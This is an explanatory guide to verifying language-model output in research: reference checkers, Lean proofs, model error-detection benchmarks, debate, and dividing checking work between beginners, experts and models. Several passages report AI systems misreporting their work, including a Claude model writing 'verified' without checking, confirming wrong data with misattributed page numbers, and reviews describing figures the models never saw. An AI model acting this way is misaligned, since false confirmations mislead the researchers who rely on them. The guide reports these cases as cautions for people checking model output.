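A reference checker looks for entries in a bibliography that don't match any real publication. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested many such checkers on 1,119 references to machine-learning papers, some real and some with known faults. Some checkers were language models without search. Others could query databases or used bibtex-updater, a program the team had written.

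| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the DOI only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 without search | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear entries | 99% | 4% |

Searching helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults, but the model still flagged almost half of the real references. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, even though every database has gaps. The combination in the last row avoids most of these false alarms. Its score is probably a best case, because the team developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

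Suppose a thesis has 200 references, four of them faulty. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search would probably catch all four but also flag about 32 real ones. The false alarms add work, but a beginner could look up all 36 references in an hour or so without any expertise.

Models wrongly flag real papers more often when the work is recent. GPT-5.1 without search wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, which appeared around or after the end of its training data. Nearly all the models also had trouble with titles one or two words away from a real one, and with real papers listed with another paper's authors. Comparing every field with the database record exposes both errors.

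Like any database search, a reference checker can't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. It would have rejected a formal version of the First Proof solution that treated an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere. A beginner can therefore let an unreliable model write the proof, because Lean checks every step regardless of its source.

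Researchers can check a Lean proof in two ways that require little mathematics. They can search the file for the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, though with a warning. They can also have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, which shows whether someone has assumed the hard part.

The researcher still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose they want to prove that a quantity a − b can never be negative. If the model declares a and b as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean accepts the proof whatever a and b stand for, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the quantity the researcher had in mind is never negative.

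Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any claim about a number that is both greater than 2 and less than 1 can be proved, because no such number exists. A reader must know both the subject and Lean's conventions to notice such a mistake in a long statement. An expert still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer.

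Lean also cannot check most research claims. It can confirm that a formula for the size of a trial follows from certain assumptions, but not whether the patients meet those assumptions.

### How many of a model's alarms are right?

A second language model can examine questions that no database or proof assistant covers, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Computer scientists usually report such a checker's recall, which is another name for its detection rate, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right.

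Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, or about 19 real errors among some 315 alarms. Alarms about anything other than the acknowledged errors counted as false. This could be slightly unfair to the models, although the team thought the models were unlikely to have found other genuine errors.

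If 15 of 16 alarms are false, an expert may be able to dismiss those quickly and act on the real one, but a beginner who can't tell them apart has to investigate all 16 and may wrongly change 15 passages that were right.

A model that flags more passages catches more errors but wastes more of the reader's time. In *FLAWS* (late 2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims and asked models to rank the passages most likely to be wrong. GPT-5's top three passages included the planted error in 19.2% of cases, and its top ten included it in 39.1%.

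| For 100 papers with one planted error each | Passages to check | Planted errors found | Passages checked per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three passages | Up to 300 | 19 | Up to 16 |
| Top ten passages | Up to 1,000 | 39 | Up to 26 |

Reading the longer list finds twice as many errors but takes more than three times as much work. Some of the other passages may contain real flaws that were already in the papers, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

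Asking a model to check the same paper repeatedly involves the same trade-off. The models in Son's study rarely found the same errors twice, so another attempt can find new ones. But suppose each attempt raises ten alarms and has a 10% chance of finding the one serious error. Ten independent attempts would raise about 100 alarms and still have a 35% chance of missing the error.

### Newer tests

Four studies from 2026 show how much the results depend on the model and the kind of error. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) compared a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the team's own system, PAT, on 29 errors in equations and proofs from Son's set. PAT divides a paper into parts, examines each closely and combines the reports.

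For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers. They tested a reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that reads a paper three times before it writes a review. They also tried the system on papers their authors had withdrawn because of real errors.

The other two studies used open models. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to log claims and unanswered questions as it reads, then tested it on 115 papers with one planted logical error each. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) audited two older models by planting 145 errors in 55 conference submissions.

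| Study | Checker | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | PAT | Real errors in equations and proofs | 90% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same errors | 55% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews per paper | Planted contradictions of main claims | Over 70% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Real errors in withdrawn papers | 16% to 26% |
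| Fang and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-8B | Planted logical errors | 27% |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | Planted errors of several kinds | 12%, or 22% when told to verify |

PAT's 90% is the most impressive figure, but PAT was tested on only 29 errors, of which it found 26, and Google's researchers were testing Google's product. They compare the result with the 21.1% that o3 scored in 2025, which makes the progress look larger than it was. That earlier score covered every kind of error, including duplicated images, and its grader was stricter about what counted as a match. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts. PAT can also search the web, where it might find public notices about these errors. Teo's team switched off web search in their test on withdrawn papers to prevent this.

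Planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. The system that found over 70% of the contradictions planted in main claims found 26% of the problems that had led authors to withdraw papers, or 16% if the review had to match the author's explanation exactly. The subject matter may explain part of the drop, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Human raters also judged that about a third of a sample of planted contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to find.

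Detection was worse for contradictions further from the main claims. Such contradictions matter less to a paper's conclusion, but a beginner who wants one number or one step of a method may depend on that kind of detail.

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi's models found 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when he added one sentence telling them to compare claims with tables and figures. In the ordinary reviews, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. A beginner who knows that the model never received the figures can discard those comments.

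### False alarms in the newer tests

Jayaram and colleagues' results show how many errors PAT found but not how many of its alarms were false. Surveys of authors who tried an earlier version of PAT give some idea. At one computer science conference, 56% of 124 respondents said its comments were mostly or entirely factual, and at another, 65% of 733 did. More than a third of the second group also said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. Authors know their own papers well enough to use the good comments and ignore the rest, which is much harder for a newcomer reading someone else's paper.

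Two people audited 120 points from the trained Qwen model's reviews, tracing each through the log to the paper. About 84% passed. Most of the failures came from the log, where the model had misread tables or added explanations that the paper doesn't give. The log helps beginners because they can at least compare a logged number with the table it came from. Reading the whole log may also help, because the model sometimes recorded a planted error there but left it out of the final review.

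Models can check work with few false alarms when they have two things to compare. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested models on finding differences between what a paper says and what its code does. In 20 papers, GPT-5 reported 75 differences, of which 66 (88%) were real. It found 51% of the 129 known differences. The true share may be lower, because differences that neither the models nor the people noticed could not be counted as missed. A researcher who reads code can check a reported difference by comparing the sentence in the paper with the relevant lines of code.

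Models also find errors that people miss. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts who assessed papers on microbes and cancer. The human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of the four, plus three that the evaluator had missed. Two other models repeated errors they had invented. The comparison covers too few cases to show who was better, but it suggests that a model helps most when someone can judge what it finds.

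### Judging an experiment's design

Beginners may also want help choosing between two ways to run an experiment. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of designs from published machine-learning papers. One design in each pair was the original, and the other had a small change that made it less sound, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. Models had to choose the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time.

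Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The figure may understate its ability, because human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, and the team had removed many pairs that models found easy. But the task was easier than a real one because one design was always better, so the model never had to decide whether a design was good enough to use.

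When models failed, they often preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, openly disclosed its weakness or followed common practice.

A beginner can easily test the model's choice by reversing the order of the pair and asking again. If the choice changes, the model's advice on that pair is useless. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time in a single order and 43% of the time in both. Its choice must therefore have changed with the order on about 46% of the pairs and been wrong both times on about 11%. When its choice stayed the same, it was right about 80% of the time (43% out of 54%). For Opus 5, the same calculation gives over 90%.

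### A model that confirmed wrong data

In a scoping review, researchers survey what has been written on a broad topic and record the same details from every source. Someone working alone might ask a model to check these records in place of a second reader. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was current in late 2024. They gave it ten sources, the review's protocol and the data a human reviewer had extracted.

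A second human reviewer found the extracted data sound. Claude's review reached the same conclusion but suggested 53 changes, of which 12 might have been useful. The researchers then deliberately corrupted the data by changing publication dates, swapping columns and rows, and inserting random sentences.

Claude detected 2 of 39 errors, even though it had new instructions to compare the data carefully with the sources. It confirmed nine of ten wrong dates. It also cited page numbers for entries that belonged to a different source or column. In Schwartz's physics project, a newer Claude model wrote "verified" when it had checked nothing.

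The study covers one old model and ten sources, and the researchers gave Claude several long documents at once, which may have made the task harder. Current models may do much better. The page numbers are still a useful warning, because they make a confirmation look like the result of a search. They also let a beginner test the confirmation easily, by opening the page and seeing whether the passage is there.

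### When a second model's agreement adds evidence

Agreement is worth something only if the second model would probably have objected to a wrong claim. Suppose a share e of the claims is wrong, and the second model approves a share a of the right claims and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of approved claims that are wrong is

e·b / (e·b + (1 − e)·a).

If 10% of claims are wrong and a second model approves 90% of the right ones but only half of the wrong ones, 5.8% of the approved claims are wrong. If it approves 90% of both, 10% of the approved claims are wrong. Claude approved or overlooked 37 of the 39 corrupted entries in the scoping review. At that rate, even if it approved every correct claim, the share of wrong claims would fall only from 10% overall to about 9.5% among those it approved.

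A third model helps if it makes different mistakes from the second. If it has the same approval rates as the second model that rejects half of the wrong claims, and the two models' errors are independent, 3.3% of the claims they both approve are wrong. A third model that approves exactly the same wrong claims as the second adds nothing.

Alharbi's two models differed in their ability to find some errors but shared a weakness with others. In the ordinary reviews without figures, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers that contradicted a table, whereas Qwen2.5-VL found 1%, so adding Pixtral would help someone who had used only Qwen. But neither model found any reversed trends, so their agreement about a trend wouldn't be evidence that it was right. The models in *HALLMARK* also shared weaknesses, and nearly all of them had the most trouble with slightly altered titles and swapped authors.

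Asking the same model again can be even less informative, since it may repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.1 did on some of Deutsch and Oca's physics questions. Models from different companies may also share an error, as those in Schwartz's project did. This can happen if, for example, they learned from similar texts or found the same unreliable web page.

A second opinion is more likely to be independent if it comes from a different kind of evidence. One model might report a result from a paper while another recalculates it from the paper's raw data. If the numbers match, a simple copying or arithmetic error is unlikely, though the dataset itself could be faulty. A beginner can also test the second model by planting a few errors in a copy of the document and counting how many it reports. If it misses most of them, its approval of the original means little. Even if it finds them all, it may miss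 real errors, as Teo's system did.

### Debate

A researcher can have two models argue for opposite answers, a method called debate, instead of asking a second model whether it agrees. The idea is that each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes and omissions, so a judge may recognise problems they could not have found alone.

The first encouraging results with human judges came from debates over questions about long stories, in which the debaters could read the story but the judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

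Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. A persuasive single adviser can easily make a wrong answer more convincing, but in a debate the side with the right answer also benefits from being persuasive.

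In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 rather than questions about stories. Those who read a debate between two models were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard from only one model. People who already held mainstream views improved more than sceptics did.

These results are more promising than those for explanations from a single model, but the judges in the story experiments could understand the text and only lacked access to it. Once a debater quoted the decisive sentence, most adults could see what it meant, and the software confirmed that quotations were genuine. A newcomer to statistics, by contrast, may read the decisive argument and still not know whether it is right. Ordinary chatbots also lack this check on quotations, so the newcomer would have to find each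 one in the source.

For example, one model might be used to defend the claim that a drug works better in women, based on a trial in which it lowered blood pressure significantly in women but not in men. The other model's reply might be that the trial never tested the difference between the groups. A beginner might not have thought of that objection, and can now check the paper for that test. They may need a textbook or a statistician to confirm that its absence matters, but they have a specific question to ask.

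Debate can't help if neither model identifies the flaw. It can also mislead if both positions are wrong, which the story experiments didn't test because one of the two answers was always right. If a researcher asks two models to argue about why the drug works better in women, both will probably argue from the assumption that it does.

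## How should a research group organise its checking?

A research group should reserve its expert's time for errors that could do lasting harm or that only an expert would notice. Two people should extract the most important data separately, and beginners can do the searches and comparisons that need no expertise. The evidence for working separately comes from systematic reviews, which inform medical treatment. Junior staff often work on these reviews, and duplicate work has long been required. Much of the remaining advice is based on judgement, and no trial appears to have tested the whole arrangement.

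### One person or two

People who prepare a systematic review first screen titles and abstracts to find studies that might qualify. They then extract each study's results and other details into tables.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) in which a crowd screened abstracts. One person missed 13.4% of the relevant studies on average, and two people missed 2.5%. If two people's errors are independent and a study is lost only when both miss it, they should miss 1.8% (0.134 × 0.134). The second screener therefore added almost a full independent check, unlike the second student in Skitka's simulated flights. But a single screener needs about 60% less time than two.

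Other estimates vary widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). It also cites one study in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another that found no change. The earlier review, *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, excluded evaluations that involved students or people without screening experience, so its figures may not apply to beginners.

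Beginners with very little training can do useful screening. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, members of Cochrane's online crowd screened 10,198 records after a training module with only five practice records. They selected 695. The review team also screened all the records and judged 123 studies eligible, of which the crowd had selected 109 (89%). If the team had read only the crowd's 695 records, it would have saved most of the work but missed 14 eligible studies.

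There is less evidence on data extraction. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study that compared ways of using a second person. In that study, Buscemi and colleagues (2006) used 30 randomised trials to compare independent extraction by two people with extraction by one person and verification by a second.

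The second arrangement, often called single extraction, produced more errors even though two people looked at the data. Mathes and colleagues put the difference at 21.7%, but call it a risk difference in one place and a relative difference in another, so its exact meaning is unclear. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Neither arrangement significantly changed the combined result of any of the six meta-analyses.

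Buscemi's team did not test why verification worked less well. One possible reason is that a verifier looks for evidence that an existing answer is right, while someone extracting independently has to find the answer.

Extraction errors are common, but they don't always matter. Mathes and colleagues describe a check in which a statistician found errors in half of the reviews from one Cochrane group. Correcting the errors changed the numerical results but, according to the researchers, none of the conclusions. Another team recalculated ten meta-analyses that each contained at least one trial with an error, and the combined result was wrong in seven.

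The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people better at extracting data. In one study that Mathes and colleagues reviewed, people with little, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in about 24% to 28% of the data, though the least experienced generally took longer. But pairs of doctoral students agreed on the results of 46% of trials, compared with 61% for pairs of experienced methodologists. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* also mentions pilot data in which less experienced people made more errors and numerical results were the worst affected. A group can therefore use beginners as extractors, but should not rely on one beginner's numbers alone.

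### When a model replaces one of the two people

A model can screen studies before any person does, or screen them separately from someone who reads them all. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) estimates that if its model had screened first, people would have had to read only 13.6% of the studies that didn't qualify, but would have missed 8.8% of those that did. If the model is a second screener, at least one person judges every study, and the group can recheck the studies on which the person and the model disagree.

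Garrison (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-5, which ranked abstracts by how likely they were to belong in Cochrane reviews. Some studies that the reviews had included ranked low, so people still had to read all the abstracts.

When models extract data, they often leave some out. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the data models extracted was usually right, but that every model missed important information. Customised instructions raised the share they found by up to 15%. Stewart-Evans and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract data for their scoping review. A person had found 206 relevant excerpts, while the model found 26 with simple instructions and 47 with detailed ones, though newer models may find more.

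Two small studies tested people who extracted data with a model's help. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers were right 85% of the time with a specialised model's suggestions and 80% without them, and they worked 27% faster with the suggestions. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in which people extracted every item correctly, 9 out of 9 with a model and 11 out of 11 without. The model saved several minutes, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper suggests that the model is safe to use, but a process that gets one item in five wrong would still get all nine right about 13% of the time.

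Errors also depend on the type of data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was right for 73% of the data on average. About 25% of the costs were wrong, compared with 9% of the patient characteristics, but another 18% of the patient characteristics were missing. A checker should recalculate the costs and search the source paper for missing patient characteristics.

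An expert may be most useful before extraction starts. *EviStreams* (2026), which presents a platform for AI-assisted extraction, reports that the definition of each data field affected quality far more than the choice of model. "Deaths", for example, could mean deaths during treatment or deaths within a year. If an expert defines the field first, the model and the beginner will look for the same number.

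### What Cochrane and its partners require

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews set out a common policy in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The policy allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods. It requires people to oversee the AI's use and holds the authors responsible for the whole review.

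Authors must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or what its results are. They should name the tool, its version and the dates of use, describe its limitations and explain why it suits their review. They may have to test it on some of their own material first. They generally don't need to report help with spelling or grammar.

The policy doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Authors have to consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, where one person often screens abstracts alone, so the model adds a check rather than replacing a person.

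Under Cochrane's standards, as quoted by Mathes and colleagues, duplicate extraction is not mandatory for study characteristics but is particularly important for outcome data, which feed directly into a review's conclusions.

### Who should check what

A research group can apply the same principle to any work that it does with a language model.

| Material | Who checks it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether references exist and their details are right | A beginner checks all of them | Evidence that database searches find these errors |
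| Quotations and copied numbers | A beginner compares all of them with the source | Mostly judgement |
| Data behind the main conclusion | Two people extract all of it separately, and an expert settles disagreements | Evidence from systematic reviews for separate work, judgement for the expert's role |
| Background details, such as where a study took place | One person extracts them and another checks a sample | Cochrane's standards and judgement |
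| Choice of method, central argument and missing literature | An expert | Evidence that specialists judge better, though they also miss errors |
| Hazardous laboratory steps, doses and advice about patients | An expert, before anyone acts | Judgement |

Working separately means each person records an answer before seeing the other's or the model's. If a group has only one beginner, the beginner can extract the data first and then compare the results with the model's. This is less reliable than using two careful people if the model leaves a lot out, but it is probably better than having the beginner approve the model's table.

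Sampling can reveal a bad batch but leaves most of its errors uncorrected. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, an online guide for researchers, recommends verifying the 20% to 30% of citations that support the core argument and spot-checking the rest. This advice is practical but untested. Suppose 5 of the 100 remaining citations misrepresent their source. A random sample of 20 will contain one of the five on average and has a 32% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one, someone should check the other 80.

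A group can also test its own arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran AI-assisted and ordinary data extraction side by side within real reviews, and people compared the results without knowing which method had produced each one. A small group could do the same with a few papers, although Gartlehner and colleagues warn that classifying errors takes subjective judgment.

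### Two hours of expert time

Suppose two doctoral students use a model to review the evidence on a drug for people with kidney disease. They are also planning a laboratory experiment and drafting a protocol for a trial. A pharmacologist can give them two hours a week.

The two students separately extract the same 40 trial results. If each gets 15% wrong and their errors are independent, about ten results will be wrong in only one student's table and about one will be wrong in both. Comparing the tables will reveal the ten, even if neither student felt unsure about any of them. The pharmacologist can then look at ten results instead of 40. If both students misread the same difficult passages, more errors will stay hidden.

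The students then list everything that needs the pharmacologist. The numbers below are invented, and a real group would have to estimate its own. Harm is rated from 1 to 10.

| Item | Chance of an error | Harm | Can the harm be undone? | Expert minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent and waste steps in the experiment | 10% | 10 | No | 30 |
| Highest dose in the trial protocol | 10% | 10 | No | 15 |
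| Ten disputed results | 60% | 6 | Yes, before publication | 25 |
| Possible gaps in the list of studies | 20% | 8 | Yes, before publication | 15 |
| Claim that the drug works better in women | 30% | 8 | Yes, before publication | 25 |
| Countries and dates of the studies | 70% | 1 | Yes | 40 |

The solvent steps and the dose come first because an error in them could cause an injury, which nobody can undo. Checking them takes 45 minutes. The students rank the other items by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would do, then dividing by the minutes needed to check. The disputed results score 0.14, the possible gaps 0.11, the claim about women 0.10, and the countries and dates 0.02. Checking the top three of these takes another 65 minutes. The students check the countries and dates themselves.

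If the students had used this score for everything, the solvent steps would have ranked fifth, at 0.03, because a scale from 1 to 10 can't show how much worse an injury is than a paragraph that needs rewriting.

The pharmacologist uses the last ten minutes to check ten randomly chosen results on which the students agree. If 5% of the agreed results are wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors 60% of the time. If the students extract new results every week at the same error rate, four weekly samples have an 87% chance of containing at least one error between them. The pharmacologist should therefore keep a running count of errors across weeks and not be reassured by a single sample without any.

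In some weeks, checking the hazardous items alone will take more than two hours. The group should then postpone some of the experiments, even if everything else is ready.

### Rules and penalties

Researchers who don't check a model's output also risk being banned from arXiv. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain incontrovertible evidence that they hadn't done so. According to 404 Media, this evidence includes fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary. According to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report, moderators flag a case, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

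Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept each new paper before they could post it on arXiv. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described somewhat softer terms to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv will ask this of authors in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and will typically lift the restriction after three such papers.

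arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. A supervisor could therefore lose access for a year because of a reference that a student never looked up. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and sanction the person responsible.

Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). None of these reports gives evidence that authors now check more carefully. A fall in fabricated references at arXiv would not prove this, because better models and reference checkers could also cause one. Comparing arXiv with similar repositories that have no such penalty would be more informative.

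Even an effective penalty might improve only the checks that arXiv can easily enforce. An author can avoid a ban by running a reference checker and still cite real papers that don't support the claims. Topaz's team, which audited biomedical papers for fabricated references, recommends that journals run automated reference checks before peer review (The Decoder). These would catch fabricated references even if authors didn't change their habits.

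### How beginners become experts

A group that divides its work this way also has to train its next experts. Beginners who use a model for every difficult step may finish more work but learn less about judging it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers. All used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

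People who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and were not significantly faster. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, reports averages of 50% with the chatbot and 67% without it, a slightly larger gap.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the chatbot learned from their own mistakes. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for chatbot users. Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to compare types of question, so the debugging result needs to be replicated.

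How people used the chatbot may also have mattered. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who repeatedly asked the chatbot to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the weaker programmers may have asked for more help.

The study lasted about an hour, but learning to judge research takes years. Python reports many errors as soon as a program runs, whereas nothing alerts a newcomer to a misread paper or an unsound comparison, so people learning to do research may get less practice from their mistakes even without a model. Most participants had no need to learn Trio for their jobs, and Shen and Tamkin did not compare the chatbot with help from a human colleague.

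*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which students with AI worked faster and did better on their tasks, but showed no significant advantage in learning. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI. Nearly all said that they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, only about matters such as project conventions and business rules. If research students do the same, a supervisor may stop hearing the questions that would have shown what they don't understand.

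A group could give beginners some of this practice through checks it already needs, such as a second extraction of data. When a student extracts the data before seeing the model's version, every disagreement shows that the student or the model has made a mistake. The student can try to work out which before the expert gives the answer. This adds little work, but nobody has shown that it trains people to catch errors in research.
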